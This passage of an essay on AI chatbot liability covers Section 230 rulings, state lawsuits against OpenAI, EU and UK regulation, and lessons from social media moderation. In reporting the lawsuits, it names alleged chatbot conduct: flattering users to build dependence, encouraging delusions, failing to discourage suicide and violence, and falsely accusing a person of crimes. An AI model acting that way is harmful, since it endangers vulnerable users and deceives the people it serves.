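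That is a good reason to excuse some companies, but negligence law can already excuse a company that took reasonable care. Immunity also ends the case early, before the company has spent a lot on lawyers. This matters most to small developers, who may not be able to afford even a case they would win.

The companies' own arguments vary with the case. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, July 2026) reported that xAI had sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, while other plaintiffs were suing xAI, arguing that the company was responsible. A court could find both responsible, since the man allegedly wrote the request and xAI built and ran the tool that answered it.

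### What judges have decided so far

In *Bouck v. Meta*, one of the closest tests of Section 230, investors accused the company of knowingly taking part in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which promoters talk up a share and then sell it at the inflated price. *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March a California federal judge found a factual dispute over whether Meta's AI tools had materially contributed to the scammers' ads. The judge let claims for negligence, unjust enrichment, and aiding and abetting fraud go ahead (*Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, 2026).

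The judge accepted that ads made with Meta's AI tools could plausibly be Meta's own creation, although finding that Meta had contributed to them would have been enough. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, call this part of the ruling unprecedented. If other courts agree with the judge, a company whose model writes a whole answer will find it hard to argue that the user is the only author.

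Meta also said that software had reviewed the ads, so no person had seen how suspicious they looked. The judge called this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use software. AI companies automate most of their checks and should expect the same reply if they make this argument. A company can still win a case without Section 230's protection. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, discusses *Bouck* and a claim by a plaintiff named Suddeth. It describes plaintiffs losing even though Section 230 didn't protect the AI-written material.

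Even a valid Section 230 defence may now take longer to succeed. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge rejects the defence. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that the ruling will force services of every size into long and costly cases. The ruling may also give plaintiffs time to obtain internal messages and test results before an appeals court decides whether the case should have gone ahead.

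In *Starbuck v. Google*, a Delaware judge relied on ordinary defamation law. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's old chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams let the case proceed in July and left the novel questions for later. She declined for now to dismiss even Starbuck's theory that Google had deliberately biased the model against him, which he said the chatbot had told him.

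The best-known chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, ended without a final answer on who is responsible for a chatbot's output. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself following an intense relationship with one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM (large language model) are speech", according to *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025).

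*Speed-Running Content Moderation* overstates this decision by describing it as a ruling that the output was a product and not protected speech. Even the Social Media Victims Law Center, which has every reason to emphasise the plaintiff's success, reports only that the judge thought it too early to decide whether the output was protected (*AI Chatbot Lawsuit Clears Key Legal Hurdle in Landmark Case*). She let product-liability claims go ahead, but the case settled in early 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

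### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The lawsuits share lawyers and much of their wording, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They say ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of designing ChatGPT to make users depend on it by flattering them and imitating emotion. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

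The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. A county court would probably struggle to verify that. OpenAI says that it has built parental controls, break reminders and other age-appropriate protections, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

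Section 230 should matter less in these cases than in *Bouck*, because a misleading claim about safety is the company's own statement, whoever wrote the chats. A company could respond by publishing how often its safeguards fail, which would do more for users, and probably for its own defence, than promising less.

The states have borrowed much of this from their cases against social media companies. In March 2026, juries awarded $375 million in New Mexico and $6 million in California in cases over harm to minors, according to The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. The plaintiffs blamed the design of the platforms, not particular posts. Meta has asked the California judge to throw out that verdict under Section 230, arguing that the young woman in the case was addicted to other people's content, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media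 Addiction Verdict*. OpenAI would struggle to make that argument because nobody else wrote ChatGPT's replies. In August, Meta settled other states' claims. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) puts the settlement at $16.7 billion, while Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) puts it at $18 billion.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, and its attorney general also wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI lawsuits, counts about 80 injury and state cases against the company. This unofficial count may be slightly high, since the blog lists Pennsylvania among the states suing OpenAI but links to a complaint about Character.AI. Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's SpaceX in November over Grok's image editor (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states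 are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). None of these state cases has produced a verdict.

### What a safety team has to show

A platform that relies on Section 230 has to show that somebody else made the content, but not that its moderation was good. If a plaintiff instead argues that a chatbot is a defective product, the quality of the safety work may decide the case.

| Issue | Platform relying on Section 230 | AI company facing a product-liability or negligence claim |
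|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Somebody else wrote the post | Usually little help, because the model wrote the answer |
| Safeguards | Their quality usually doesn't matter | They were reasonable, given the alternatives |
| Known risks | Knowing about a harmful post usually doesn't end the protection | Staff tested for foreseeable harm and acted on what they found |
| Warnings | Usually irrelevant | Users, or their parents, had adequate warning |

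Many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Suppose a company could add a safeguard that ends role-play about suicide and offers a crisis line. Each year it would cost $4 million to run and would wrongly interrupt 50,000 harmless chats. If each interruption costs a user the equivalent of $20, the total burden is $5 million. If the safeguard would prevent ten serious injuries a year, and a court values each at $2 million, the benefit is $20 million and leaving it out looks careless. If it would prevent only two, the benefit is $4 million and the company has a reasonable defence. Juries rarely calculate this so precisely, but the safety team is most likely to have the figures.

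The team's records can therefore help either side. A dated test and a reason for rejecting a safeguard may show that the company took care, while a message containing an engineer's ignored warning will help the plaintiff. Vykhrest argues that companies that hide problems to avoid liability usually see the problems leak and lose public trust as well, though some executives will conclude that staff should write less down.

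OpenAI disputes that product law applies at all. Families are suing it in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which they say ChatGPT encouraged or helped to plan. In October 2026, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In an earlier filing, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

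That defence becomes harder to make the more closely a company monitors its users. British Columbia's case over Tumbler Ridge depends largely on what OpenAI's staff had already seen. AI companies thus face the same problem as Prodigy, since a company that looks for danger may acquire duties that a less careful one avoids. Congress solved this for platforms by protecting those that moderate. It could similarly protect AI companies' good-faith monitoring and reporting, while leaving them liable for their models' output.

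### How European and British law classifies chatbots

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. A service qualifies once it reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature had 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). The figure for the six months to September 2025 was 120.4 million, according to *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (Reuters, 2026).

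By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors or to users' mental health, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

It is unclear whether the designation covers ordinary chat, which often doesn't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and doesn't seem to have separated its functions. They argue that chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If it doesn't, the audit could examine how ChatGPT cites a news site but leave out how it handles a three-hour conversation with a suicidal teenager. The designation also doesn't settle who pays when an answer harms someone.

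Britain's Online Safety Act covers services based on what they let people do. In an open letter in November 2024, the regulator Ofcom said the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output, or chatbots they have built, with one another, or if it searches several websites or databases. Services that can generate pornography must check users' ages. A chatbot that talks to only one person and never searches could fall outside the Act. In February 2026, the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

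### Experts, launches and languages

Courts usually get involved after somebody has been hurt. Practitioners who worked on social media trust and safety mostly give advice about an earlier stage, when a company decides who works on a product and who can delay it.

Vykhrest's first lesson is that child development experts, clinicians and others who understand a harm should work inside product teams from the start, not just test the finished model. AI companies have partly followed this. Vykhrest credits the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI with bringing in such experts. Anthropic also took advice from a crisis-support organisation, and OpenAI had clinicians review its definitions of distress. It is harder to tell whether companies listen to experts when following their advice would cost money. Carozza and Nossel point out that OpenAI calls its mental health council "non-binding".

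Experts need somebody with the power to delay a launch. Most of the roughly dozen suits described in NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 despite internal warnings, and that it cut months of safety testing to one week to launch before Google's Gemini. No court has ruled on these allegations. Anthropic's detection of spam before it released its computer-use tool is a better example, but it shows only that safety staff could shape a launch, not that they could stop one. A company could settle this doubt by naming the person who can delay a release and recording the reasons whenever an executive overrules that person.

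Social media companies learned about languages only after serious harm. Meta admitted that people had used its platform to incite violence against Myanmar's Rohingya minority. Vykhrest recalls that early moderation systems often ignored cultural context, so they removed too much in some places and too little in others. AI companies sell worldwide from the start. Yet when Carozza and Nossel wrote in December 2025, OpenAI offered products in over 150 countries, while its mental health council had only one member based outside North America, a Briton. The council's make-up doesn't show how well ChatGPT responds to a distressed person in Amharic. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish safety results for each language, using test questions written by people who speak it.

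### The people who read the worst material

A typical outsourced moderator reviews hundreds of items a day, earns little and has seconds for each decision, according to research summarised in *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025). Many of the items show abuse or violence. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

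At least one AI company repeated the mistake early. *Time* reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had used a contractor in Kenya whose workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for a filter. Some of the workers said the job had traumatised them. They did this work before ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't show how OpenAI treats reviewers now, but AI companies publish very little about who reads flagged conversations or under what conditions.

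Classifiers can spare reviewers much of this material, but they can also make the remaining job worse, because software handles the easy items and leaves reviewers with eight hours of doubtful and horrible ones. Companies can blur images, mute sound, limit hours on the worst queues and pay for counselling. Written chats are harder to soften, because a reviewer has to read the words to decide whether a threat is real.

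### Could a chatbot have an Oversight Board?

Meta set up its Oversight Board after scandals over Myanmar and foreign interference in elections. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the board to review a decision, and Meta can also refer cases. Meta must follow the board's ruling on an individual post, but not its wider policy recommendations. The board judges limits on speech by international human rights law.

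No AI company has accepted an outside check on its model's answers comparable to Meta's Oversight Board. Carozza and Nossel advise AI companies to let users object to false or harmful answers, to reply to those users, and to give them access to a human in cases of severe harm. They also want companies to bring in more human experts during wars and disasters, and to stop models from repeating information that the company has removed for good reason. They praise Meta as the only social media company to accept meaningful outside oversight, but they are members of the board and so have an interest in defending it. Appel notes that critics formed a rival "Real Facebook Oversight Board" to demand more independence.

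An oversight board for a chatbot would have no post to restore, so it would need a different job from Meta's board. It could study an answer that a user chose to submit, decide how the model should have responded, and ask the company to test a fix on hundreds of similar requests. Meta's board can hear only a tiny share of all disputes, which is a serious weakness when each ruling concerns one post. That weakness would matter less if one ruling changed the model for everyone. But a bad ruling would then affect everyone too, so the board should see test results before and after each change.

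### The case against copying the platforms

The 33 content moderation professionals in Blackwell's workshops agreed that good moderation is consistent, sensitive to context and explainable, and that technology companies repeatedly fail to achieve this. Blackwell blames low-paid outsourced labour, underinvestment, vague rules written from a Western point of view, and the pursuit of growth. An AI company that copied a platform's staffing and budgets might well fail in the same ways.

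*Speed-Running Content Moderation* objects to AI companies concentrating on filters that block or allow content, because they are still asking the platforms' old question of what should stay up. It recommends using the input filter mainly to tell the model more about the user's situation, spending most of the money on training, and treating an output filter that triggers often as a sign that something earlier has gone wrong. Its author works for a company that sells expert evaluations of AI answers, so the advice suits the company's business, though that doesn't make it wrong.

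Bad moderation can also be better than none. After Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he cut half the staff and reinstated more than 6,000 banned accounts. Blackwell cites research finding that the average proportion of hate speech on the platform quadrupled in the following weeks. Part of that increase may have come from the reinstated accounts, whose bans had themselves been a form of moderation.

Blackwell mostly criticizes what companies funded and whom they listened to, and new technical methods won't fix either problem. An AI company that lets its sales team set the launch date has copied the platforms' worst habit without using any of their tools, even if its model is excellent.
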